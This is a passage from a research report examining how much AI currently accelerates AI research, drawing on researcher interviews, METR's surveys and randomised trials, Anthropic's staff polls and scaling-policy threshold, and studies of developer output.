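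| 4 | 10 | 10 (3 years'), 2.5–3.3 (10 years') | 2–5 | 2–5 | "massively" | little |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 (3 years'), 5–10 (10 years') | 1.05 | 1.1–1.15 | 1.15–1.2 | 1.05 |

The direct answers about overall progress run from 1.5 to 20. Kokotajlo and Lifland put their log-mean at about 5. (A log-mean averages the logarithms of the answers, so that one very high answer doesn't dominate.)

The researchers disagreed about how the speedup would change over time, which a single multiplier for each person doesn't show. Researcher 4 thought the first three years' worth of progress would take less than four months, but the next seven years' worth would take about three years, only a little over twice the normal speed. Researcher 5 expected the speedup to grow, with the first three years' worth taking a year and the next seven years' worth taking at most one more. Interviewees gave arguments for both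 patterns. One expected the easy improvements to run out unless compute grew faster too. Another expected a new paradigm comparable to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) within 3 to 10 years, and thought abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading to it.

Most of the five said the main bottleneck was how long experiments take to run, and one said that experiments were already waiting for chips. They disagreed about the extent to which better thinking could get around this. One argued that good researchers already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so a company that found more of those could gain a lot. Some thought chips were already well used, but another blamed poor communication and overloaded executives for a good deal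 of waste.

Small experiments were the most promising area because coding time is usually their main limit. But some methods only work at scale. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2. Another pointed to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for particular tasks, which uses little compute and is limited mostly by a shortage of skilled people. A company with abundant labour could move towards such work, and a production function fitted to its present mix of projects would not account for that shift.

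### Why the parts do not multiply to the whole

Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied each researcher's speed-ups for the separate factors and got a log-mean of about 14, nearly three times the log-mean of the direct answers. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of the questions and the short time people spent on them.

The individual answers are less uniform than the averages suggest. Researcher 1's four factors multiply to 1.9, which agrees with the direct answers. Researcher 5's product is about 1.5, well below the direct answers of 3 to 10. Researcher 3's is somewhere between 400 and 20,000, against a direct answer of 20. Researchers 2 and 4 answered partly in words, but their products would probably also exceed their direct answers. If Researcher 3's product was averaged in as about 2,800, the middle of its range on a log scale, the other four products would have a log-mean of about 4,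 close to those researchers' direct answers, and most of the gap would come from Researcher 3.

Some of the gap also comes from comparing different quantities. Most of the factor answers refer to the experimental part of a single project, while the direct answers refer to AI progress as a whole, including the contribution of larger training runs. If software accounts for half of normal progress, software progress must be 9 times as fast to make overall progress 5 times as fast, and 9 is considerably closer to 14. The four factors also leave out the time saved on coding and analysis, which has the opposite effect. If people's work takes up half of a project, removing it doubles the speed before any of the four factors applies, which may explain Researcher 5's answers.

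But multiplying the factors also exaggerates the total gain, because different factors can count the same saving. If a bug would have made an experiment fail, catching it beforehand saves all the chip-hours for that run, and replacing the run with one a hundredth of the size saves nearly all of them, but a company can only save those chip-hours once. The interview script may have raised researchers' estimates of the factors further. It listed four kinds of gain and no losses, and for every bottleneck a researcher raised, the interviewer asked whether abundant labour could get around it. One researcher, without being asked about losses, said that so many new workers might mostly make work for one another, for instance by having to review each other's code.

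The direct answers deserve more weight because a person who thinks about the whole company can roughly allow for overlaps and losses. But they are still guesses, and the average answer from the same five people differed almost threefold between two reasonable ways of asking.

### Which tasks researchers expected AI to take over first

In Forethought's scenario, AI automates every research task at once. In interviews for Epoch AI, published in August 2024, Owen asked eight participants which tasks AI would automate first. Three worked or had recently worked at large industry laboratories. The others came from open-source projects, universities and a start-up, so most were not frontier researchers.

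Respondents thought coding, debugging and monitoring training runs would be relatively easy to automate. Such work is often repetitive and time-consuming, and people can usually check whether a bug fix worked. Setting research directions and interpreting results seemed harder to automate because they require new ideas and long chains of reasoning. Respondents were divided or unsure about detailed planning, making code run efficiently, and organising training across many chips.

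The participants disagreed much more about how far automation would go in five years. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions. By their own accounts of how they spent their time, this could cover half or more of their work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The remaining two expected only modest help for research, and one participant called a 20 to 50 per cent rise in productivity an extremely optimistic upper limit. The two optimists have turned out to be closest on coding, judging by Kwa's remark in July 2026 that people now write very little code by hand.

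Owen also showed participants two test tasks that AI systems of the time could not do. Six of the eight said that an AI able to fix a difficult timing bug in GPU code, and similar bugs, would significantly accelerate AI research. Five said the same of an AI that could modify a language model's attention mechanism and test the result. These answers don't specify how large the speedup would be, and one participant warned that the share of working hours AI automates could be a poor guide to how much faster research goes. A forecaster can learn from interviews like these which tasks will still need people, but not how much those tasks will slow the rest of the research.

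### What hypothetical questions can identify

Questions about small changes measure something different from questions about large ones. The table extends the earlier CES example, with equal weights and fixed compute, to other increases in labour.

| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 900 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 30 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 298 |

If a respondent says that twice the labour would give 1.4 times the progress, we can infer that the output elasticity of labour is about 0.5, but we learn almost nothing about σ. For a doubling of labour, the three values of σ imply answers between 1.38 and 1.47, which no one can tell apart by intuition. They imply completely different answers for 900 times the labour.

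A question about a large change isn't enough by itself to determine σ either. Suppose a researcher says that 900 times the labour would make algorithmic progress 5 times as fast. If progress is proportional to research effort, that answer fits a σ of 1 with a labour elasticity of 0.24 as well as it fits a σ of 0.72 with a labour elasticity of 0.5. Distinguishing the two requires the same researcher to answer a question about a small change too.

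Cunningham and colleagues propose asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. In an invented example, a manager says that progress would be 1.3 times as fast with twice the researchers, 1.4 times as fast with twice the compute, and 1.9 times as fast with both. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, so λ, the exponent for duplicated work, is about 0.93 (2^0.93 ≈ 1.9). The other two answers then imply an output elasticity of labour of 0.41 and a σ of 0.72.

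If the manager had said 1.8 for doubling both, the elasticity of labour would hardly change, at 0.37, but σ would rise to 1.12, making labour and compute substitutes instead of complements. When σ is exactly 1, the separate gains multiply to give 1.3 × 1.4 = 1.82, so an answer above 1.82 implies complements and one below it implies substitutes. Few managers could say whether doubling both would give 1.8 or 1.9 times the progress, yet in Forethought's scenario, with 900 times the labour, an answer of 1.9 implies a speed-up of 3.5 and 1.8 implies 21.

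The proposal would therefore produce a useful estimate of labour's elasticity but a nearly useless estimate of σ. Its advantage is that managers have experienced changes similar to the hypothetical one. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, so a manager may well have seen a team double.

A question about having ten times as many researchers would help estimate σ, since the answers in the table range from 2.4 to 4.6. A company that triples in size each year is nine times as large after two years, so managers have some experience with growth on that scale. But compute grew about as fast over the same years, and no manager has seen the number of researchers multiply while the number of chips stayed the same.

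## Surveys of how much AI speeds up work now

Estimating how much AI helps today takes less imagination than picturing a company with 900 times the labour, because researchers have used the tools and know roughly what they got done with them. They still have to guess how much they would have got done without AI, and that gets harder the longer they have worked with it.

### Five answers from 2024 and 2025

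Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey about the best and median researchers, run between November 2024 and March 2025, also had an optional question about the current multiplier on algorithmic progress, compared with research without any AI released after 2022. Five people answered, giving 1.05–1.1, 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2, for a median of 1.2. The lowest answer came from a former frontier researcher, and leaving it out would raise the median to 1.25.

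Judging by their other answers, at least two respondents seem to have confused how much more work researchers get done with how much faster research goes. Under the square-root rule, a labour speed-up of 1.2 would make algorithmic progress only 1.1 times as fast. AI 2027 used a multiplier of 1.05 for December 2024.

Most of the answers date from November 2024, three months before Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. They reflect what a few frontier researchers thought before coding agents were widely used, so they are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up work in 2026.

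### METR's survey of technical workers

METR's survey of February to April 2026 is far larger, and it asked people about their own work instead of a company's progress. The 349 participants included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had programmed for 12 years, used AI for programming for 19 months, and used coding agents for 7 months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

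METR found participants through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's professional contacts, and paid about 70 per cent of them. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. People with unusual or strong views about AI may well have been more likely to reply.

Three of METR's main questions were about value, which it defined as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". Participants estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves their team would have needed in place of AI, and what fraction of that month's value they would have delivered without AI. METR asked separately about speed, meaning how much less time their tasks took with AI.

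The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2, and the median for speed was 3. METR intended the questions about months and fractions to give matching results, since someone who would have needed two months without AI should have delivered about half as much in one, but the answers differed noticeably. If we apply the square-root rule to the value medians, algorithmic progress would be 18 to 41 per cent faster, depending only on how METR phrased the question.

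For one of the value questions, participants also gave estimates for a year earlier and a year ahead. Their median estimates were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. By these estimates, the value multiplier rose by about 54 per cent over the past year, and participants expected it to rise by only 25 per cent over the next. The 2025 figure is close to the speedup that developers believed they got from AI in METR's controlled trial that year, when they overestimated its effect by 40 percentage points.

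### Why speed gains exceed value gains

METR expected larger gains in speed than in value because of the task substitution described earlier. It gives the example of an academic who uses AI to make a small website. Suppose the website takes four hours of a 40-hour week and would have taken 30 times as long without AI, while AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours. Without AI, the same output would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the academic is 3.9 times as fast.

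But the academic would never have spent 120 hours on that website. If it is as useful as six hours of ordinary work, the academic produced 42 hours' worth of value in a 40-hour week, a gain of 5 per cent.

Speed can also understate value, for instance when AI lets someone do an important task they could not have done without it. METR thinks speed usually overstates value. It had expected many cases like the website, so it was surprised that the gap between its medians was not larger.

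### How far the answers can be trusted

METR gave each of the 359 responses it received points for contradictions and signs of carelessness, and dropped the 10 that scored above a cut-off. Respondents got three points, for example, for reporting that AI raised speed but lowered value, or for claiming longer experience with AI agents than with language models in general. The most common problem was that the shares of a working week added up to far more than 100 per cent. Changing the cut-off made little difference to most results, but the median for speed was sensitive to it.

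These consistency checks are lenient. A respondent whose answers implied a gain of 1.4 on the months question and 2.7 on the fraction question would have lost no points for the difference. Answers to the value questions were only moderately correlated across respondents. A respondent who overestimates AI's help by the same amount in every answer would also pass the checks.

METR also asked what participants would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median was 29 per cent of salary, which seems consistent with a large gain in value. METR regards this as weak evidence because it used an AI model to estimate salaries from participants' employers and locations, some participants offered more than their entire pay, and much of the benefit of AI goes to employers.

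METR looked more closely at the seven people who gave at least two value estimates of 10 or more. Two had public results that METR could see, and it was confident that both were overstating the gain. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions did not match its sense of what AI agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this showed a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. It had too little information to judge the other two.

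People reported higher value gains if they used AI more, had used it for longer, worked at start-ups, or used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. METR's staff reported the lowest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew of its earlier findings on overestimation.

### Surveys of Anthropic's staff

When Anthropic assesses a new model, it surveys some of its technical staff and reports their answers in the model's system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. These staff work at a frontier company, so their answers are more directly relevant to AI research than those of METR's participants. But most of the samples are tiny, and Anthropic publishes much less about its questions than METR does.

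In an earlier and broader survey of its engineers and researchers, Anthropic found that they used Claude in 60 per cent of their work and reported being 50 per cent more productive. The table shows results from three later system cards, with productivity gains converted to multiples, so a gain of 100 per cent appears as 2.

| Model | Respondents | Reported productivity | Could the model replace an entry-level researcher? |
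|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 heavy users of Claude Code | Median 2, mean 3.2 | None thought so |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff in a range of roles | Median 2, mean 2.5, range 1.3 to 8 | At first, 2 said it already could, 3 thought it likely within three months, and 11 thought it unlikely |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 130 on productivity, 18 on replacement | Geometric mean about 4 | 1 said it already could, and 4 gave it a 50 per cent chance within three months |

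The median answer was the same for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but Anthropic surveyed intensive users of its coding agent about Opus 4.5 and deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure roles for Opus 4.6. If heavy users gain more, as they did in METR's survey, a better model could have produced the same median among people who used it less.

The rise to 4 with Mythos Preview is harder to explain by the choice of average. A geometric mean can never be higher than the ordinary mean of the same answers, so the geometric mean for Opus 4.6 was at most 2.5. Reported productivity, measured by the geometric mean, therefore rose by at least 60 per cent between the two surveys. Some of that rise could still come from differences in the respondents or the survey method. The figure of 130 respondents comes from METR, which describes the Mythos survey as a Slack poll.

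Anthropic's question about replacement was whether the model could take over the job of an entry-level researcher, if necessary after three months' work on its scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks). Five of the 16 respondents first said that Opus 4.6 could do this or probably would, but Anthropic reported the number as zero in its summary. A likely explanation appears in the Mythos card, where Anthropic writes that such numbers fell after a "clarifying dialogue" at the previous release. Anthropic held no such dialogue for Mythos Preview and suspects that the numbers would have fallen again if it had.

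A conversation like that can correct a misunderstanding, but it can also nudge employees towards the answer their company expects. Either way, nearly a third of the sample changed their minds about a fairly concrete question. Estimating productivity involves a much vaguer comparison, so their answers there could be at least as unstable.

Staff gave similar reasons for doubting that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could replace a colleague. They said the models had trouble managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understood the organisation's priorities poorly, and lacked taste. A person who makes up for these weaknesses could get much more done with a model that would be of limited use alone. A fourfold gain in productivity is therefore compatible with hardly anyone thinking the model could do a junior researcher's job.

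### Fourfold productivity and twofold progress

Anthropic runs these surveys partly to check whether a model has reached a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions its models require. In the version that applied to Mythos Preview, a model reaches the threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI automation dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, not acceleration from hiring more people or buying more chips.

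In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not reach this threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Anthropic relied mainly on experience of using the model, which did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. It gave less weight to the productivity survey, whose results seem at first sight to suggest that the model did reach the threshold.

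Anthropic tracks its own models' capabilities with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmark results into one score. The company compares how fast its best score rose before and after a chosen date. Depending on the date, the later rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one.

Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributes the acceleration to advances by human researchers, who it says had little help from the models available at the time. It considers this its most direct evidence, but gave the details only to outside reviewers because the research is sensitive. It also points out that any AI contribution to building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models. This seems only weakly reassuring because, as Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) argues, if less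 capable models had caused a large acceleration, we should expect a better model to cause an even larger one.

Anthropic reconciles the survey with its conclusion by estimating how much the productivity gain speeds up AI progress. Compute limits the effect, because promising ideas need testing at scale. Anthropic's best estimate of how progress responds to researchers' output implies an overall speed-up of less than 2x. Anthropic says that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40x, roughly ten times the gain it observed.

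Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, accepts the principle but considers 40 far too high. In its own conversion, two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs, and the output elasticity of labour is 0.55. A labour speed-up of 4 then makes algorithmic progress 4^0.55 = 2.14 times as fast. Because training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, overall progress is (2/3 × 2.14) + 1/3 = 1.76 times as fast.

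To double overall progress, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast, since (2/3 × 2.5) + 1/3 = 2. That takes a labour speed-up of about 5.3. Redwood Research estimates that the speed-up would need to be about 8 under the AI Futures Project's model. The next table repeats the conversion for other elasticities. Redwood Research finds elasticities of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and Anthropic's figure of 40 would be right at an elasticity of roughly 0.25.

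| Output elasticity of labour | Overall progress if labour goes 4 times as fast | Labour speed-up needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 39 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

So Anthropic's two statements can both be true, depending on the elasticity. At 0.25, progress is only about 1.3 times as fast and the company is far from the threshold. At 0.55 it is close to the threshold, and at 0.7 it has already passed it. Redwood Research called on Anthropic to publish the model behind its conversion or let outsiders review it.

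### What the fourfold gain measures

The conversion also assumes that the 4 is a labour speed-up for the whole company, which Redwood Research takes to mean that AI helps as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast without it. Redwood thinks this is very unlikely. Its low-confidence guess is a speed-up of about 1.55 for technical work as a whole and 1.75 for research engineering, and it believes well-informed Anthropic employees would give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. With an elasticity of 0.55, a labour speed-up of 1.55 makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

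Anthropic describes the poll's measure only as "productivity uplift" relative to no AI assistance, which could mean several things. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys compare how long their current tasks take with and without AI. If so, their answers measure speed and include tasks like the academic's website. In METR's own survey, the medians for value were between 47 and 67 per cent of the median for speed. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, a fourfold gain in speed would mean a gain in value of about 1.9 to 2.7 times. This adjustment is rough because the two groups do different work, but it would put the company well below the threshold at any elasticity up to 0.55.

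Anthropic's experience with individual claims also suggests caution. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff reported several times that it had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution was real, but smaller or of a different kind than people had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it looked mainly at positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

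Redwood Research would prefer to survey employees who understand the definitions and are interested in forecasting, rather than a representative sample of staff. This would solve the problem of vague wording, but it could select people who already have a view about AI timelines. If Redwood became convinced that the labour speed-up was 4, its median estimate for when AI will automate coding would move from about four years away to 1.3 years away.

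Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they use it to test whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or training compute. In their calibration, this requires each additional point on the ECI to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear gain in February 2025, and that Anthropic's models had improved by 16 points by the release of Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the required 15 per cent.

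At 15 per cent per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold over the same period. The calculation is rough, partly because it combines a survey about Mythos Preview with a different model's score. It also averages over a period in which coding agents improved greatly, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has probably been rising.

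## Experiments and work records that test self-reports

Survey respondents who say AI makes them four times as productive have to guess how much they would have done in the same month without it. Researchers can measure the difference with an experiment that allows AI on some tasks and forbids it on others, but so far they have done this only for tasks lasting a few hours. Evidence about the later steps from faster tasks to faster research comes from company records and from tests of what AI agents can do alone.

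### METR's randomised trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which measured time saved on a task. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers finished 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

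Developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20 per cent, an error of about 40 percentage points. They thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they had worked 0.84 times as fast. The 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists who forecast the result were even further off, expecting AI to cut the time by nearly 40 per cent.

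The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but they misjudged how much difference AI made. METR also relied on developers to report their own hours, but they only had to report how long each task took. METR then estimated AI's effect by comparing tasks randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. If developers underreport their hours by the same proportion with and without AI, the error cancels out.

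Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions.

The slowdown is weak evidence about AI research in 2026, because the tools are out of date and these developers knew their code so well that AI had less to add. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects. The misjudgement is harder to dismiss, because people with years of experience were wrong about whether AI was helping them at all, even after many hours of using it.

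### Why the second trial probably understates the gain

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. In it, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. The next table compares the results that METR (2026) published in February with those of the first trial.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
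| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither group shows a clear gain. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

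Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by declining. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer left out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

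A trial can miss a large speedup if developers withhold the tasks that AI helps with most. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, so AI makes the developer 1.9 times as fast. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial would show no gain.

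Unfinished tasks may bias the result in the same direction. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. If developers tend to abandon the slowest no-AI tasks, the finished ones make unaided work look faster than it is. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task took, because they worked on something else while they waited.

METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, partly because participants said so, but its first trial gave us reason to doubt such self-reports. Participants' refusal to work without AI is somewhat better evidence, since it cost them money, but it doesn't necessarily show that AI made them faster. Some developers in the first trial said that working with AI took less effort, which would be reason enough to keep using it.

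The design is hard to fix. METR could assign each person to use AI for all tasks or for none, which would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but even more people would probably refuse to take part. It is also considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which METR chooses the tasks.

### Time savings in coding transcripts

METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts collected from seven staff members in January 2026. This method avoids the problem of refusals because nobody has to give up AI. An AI model read shortened transcripts and estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful parts of the work. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff member spent, counting each ten-minute period in which the person typed at least one message. The resulting time-savings factors ranged from 1.5 to 13.

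Like the trials, this method measures time rather than value, and it covers only tasks where people chose to use AI. Someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is 2.5 times as fast overall. People would also have skipped many of the tasks if they hadn't had AI. One staff member reviewed eight pieces of their own work and found that about half of the time it would have taken without AI, by their estimate, was for things they would not have done without it.

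The estimates of unaided time are probably too high as well. METR had only 34 human estimates to compare with the AI model's. The model's estimates were typically off by a factor of two or three, and they were usually higher than the human ones. They were also for a generic engineer, while METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in and would finish sooner.

Because of these problems, METR treats the savings as a soft upper bound on the true gain. The true gain could be higher if AI helps people even more with work that does not appear in the transcripts, although METR doubts that this was true of its own staff.

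METR also asked several of the seven how much faster AI had made them on particular days. Every answer was below the estimate from the transcripts. So replacing self-reports with records doesn't always lower the estimate, especially when the records cover only work done with AI.

The person with the largest savings ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR thinks its trials may miss gains from running agents in parallel, because it designed them around one task at a time. But the extra tasks people take on this way may be less valuable.

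### From written code to finished software

Saving time on tasks helps a company only if it gets more finished work as a result. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have passed review. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

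The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of this rise, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with further use.

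Even the figure of 1.46 is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. When He and colleagues compared AI users only with developers who had not yet started, the average gain was 14 per cent by one method and 18 per cent by another, and neither was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. They think these methods attribute too much of the rapid growth in early 2026 to a general trend.

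Starting to use AI raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, where the gain was not statistically significant. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on large, old projects and got no faster.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But pull requests measure the amount of work, and He and colleagues say they cannot tell how much the added code was worth.

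The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle and could not keep up. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later had to undo. That result may not apply to research, because faulty software often fails visibly, but a faulty experiment can produce a plausible number that misleads people for months.

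Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows activity after developers adopted all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

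| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Multiple of activity without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

A 180 per cent rise in commits led to only 30 per cent more releases. Demirer and colleagues argue that human work limits the later stages, since someone still has to review the code and decide what to release. They model each stage with a CES function that combines output from the previous stage with human effort, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This is a different elasticity from the one between research labour and compute, but the arithmetic is the same. With equal weights, unlimited output from one stage could raise output at the next by at most 26 per cent, unless AI also did some of the human work there. Newer agents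 do some of that work, which is one reason the measured gains do not shrink more between stages.

The number of releases may understate the gain if each release now contains more improvements. But Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, with no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. People may need time to find new apps, or the additional ones may not be very good.

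An AI company's researchers don't need to find customers for each discovery, so some of these losses should be smaller for them. But they need chips to run their experiments, which most app developers don't. The 1.3 is therefore a poor estimate of the gain in research, though it is a good reason not to measure research progress by code output.

### What AI companies measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the constraint, and engineers in He and colleagues' study seem to have met the same obstacle.

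Anthropic has a similar but much larger example than the academic's website. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were clearly useful, but probably not worth four years of an engineer's time.

Other measures test whether Claude can do parts of research. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

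The figure of 52 measures the speed of the code, not of the researcher. To turn it into a labour speed-up, we would need to know how long a person would take to reach the same result, but Anthropic gives a person's time only for the first fourfold gain. We would also need to know how much of AI research consists of problems like this, where someone has already set the goal and a computer can score each attempt.

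Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose what to do next. It found 129 moments when a researcher using Claude Code had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. Since Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, this result does not show that the model has better judgement than researchers. The trend is more informative, because on the same moments the suggestions of the best model from five months earlier were preferred only 51 per cent of the time.

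People still have to step in fairly often. On the most open-ended coding tasks, 76 per cent of sessions in May 2026 succeeded without corrections, up from 26 per cent six months earlier. Claude graded the sessions, and the success rate could also change if people gave it different tasks.

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" corresponds to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where a person only supervises. Anthropic classified the work from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to assess AI-generated work is risky.

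The index measures the share of work that AI does, not how much faster researchers work. If the 26 per cent were a share of the hours that people would have needed, and that work now took them no time while the rest took as long as before, researchers would work 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be lower, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads, or considerably higher, because AI also helps with most of the rest.

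OpenAI makes the more specific claim that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. If true, the model saved time on actual AI development, but this is a single case that OpenAI selected. The claim appeared in OpenAI's publicity for GPT-5.6 Sol, not in the model's 81-page system card.

### Agents given a whole research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could do a research project by itself. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days,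 $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, and ran hundreds of experiments and checks. Before the test, 9 of 11 collaborators, who study AI agents, had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

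But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, then dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours after weak tests on small datasets. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5 hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Throughout, AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws the authors later raised, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach.

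Owen's interviewees described much the same division in 2024, with coding easier to automate than deciding what to try or what a result means. But in an Anthropic experiment, AI agents outperformed two human researchers on the problem of whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best possible. The researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, so the agents could check every idea against a number. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

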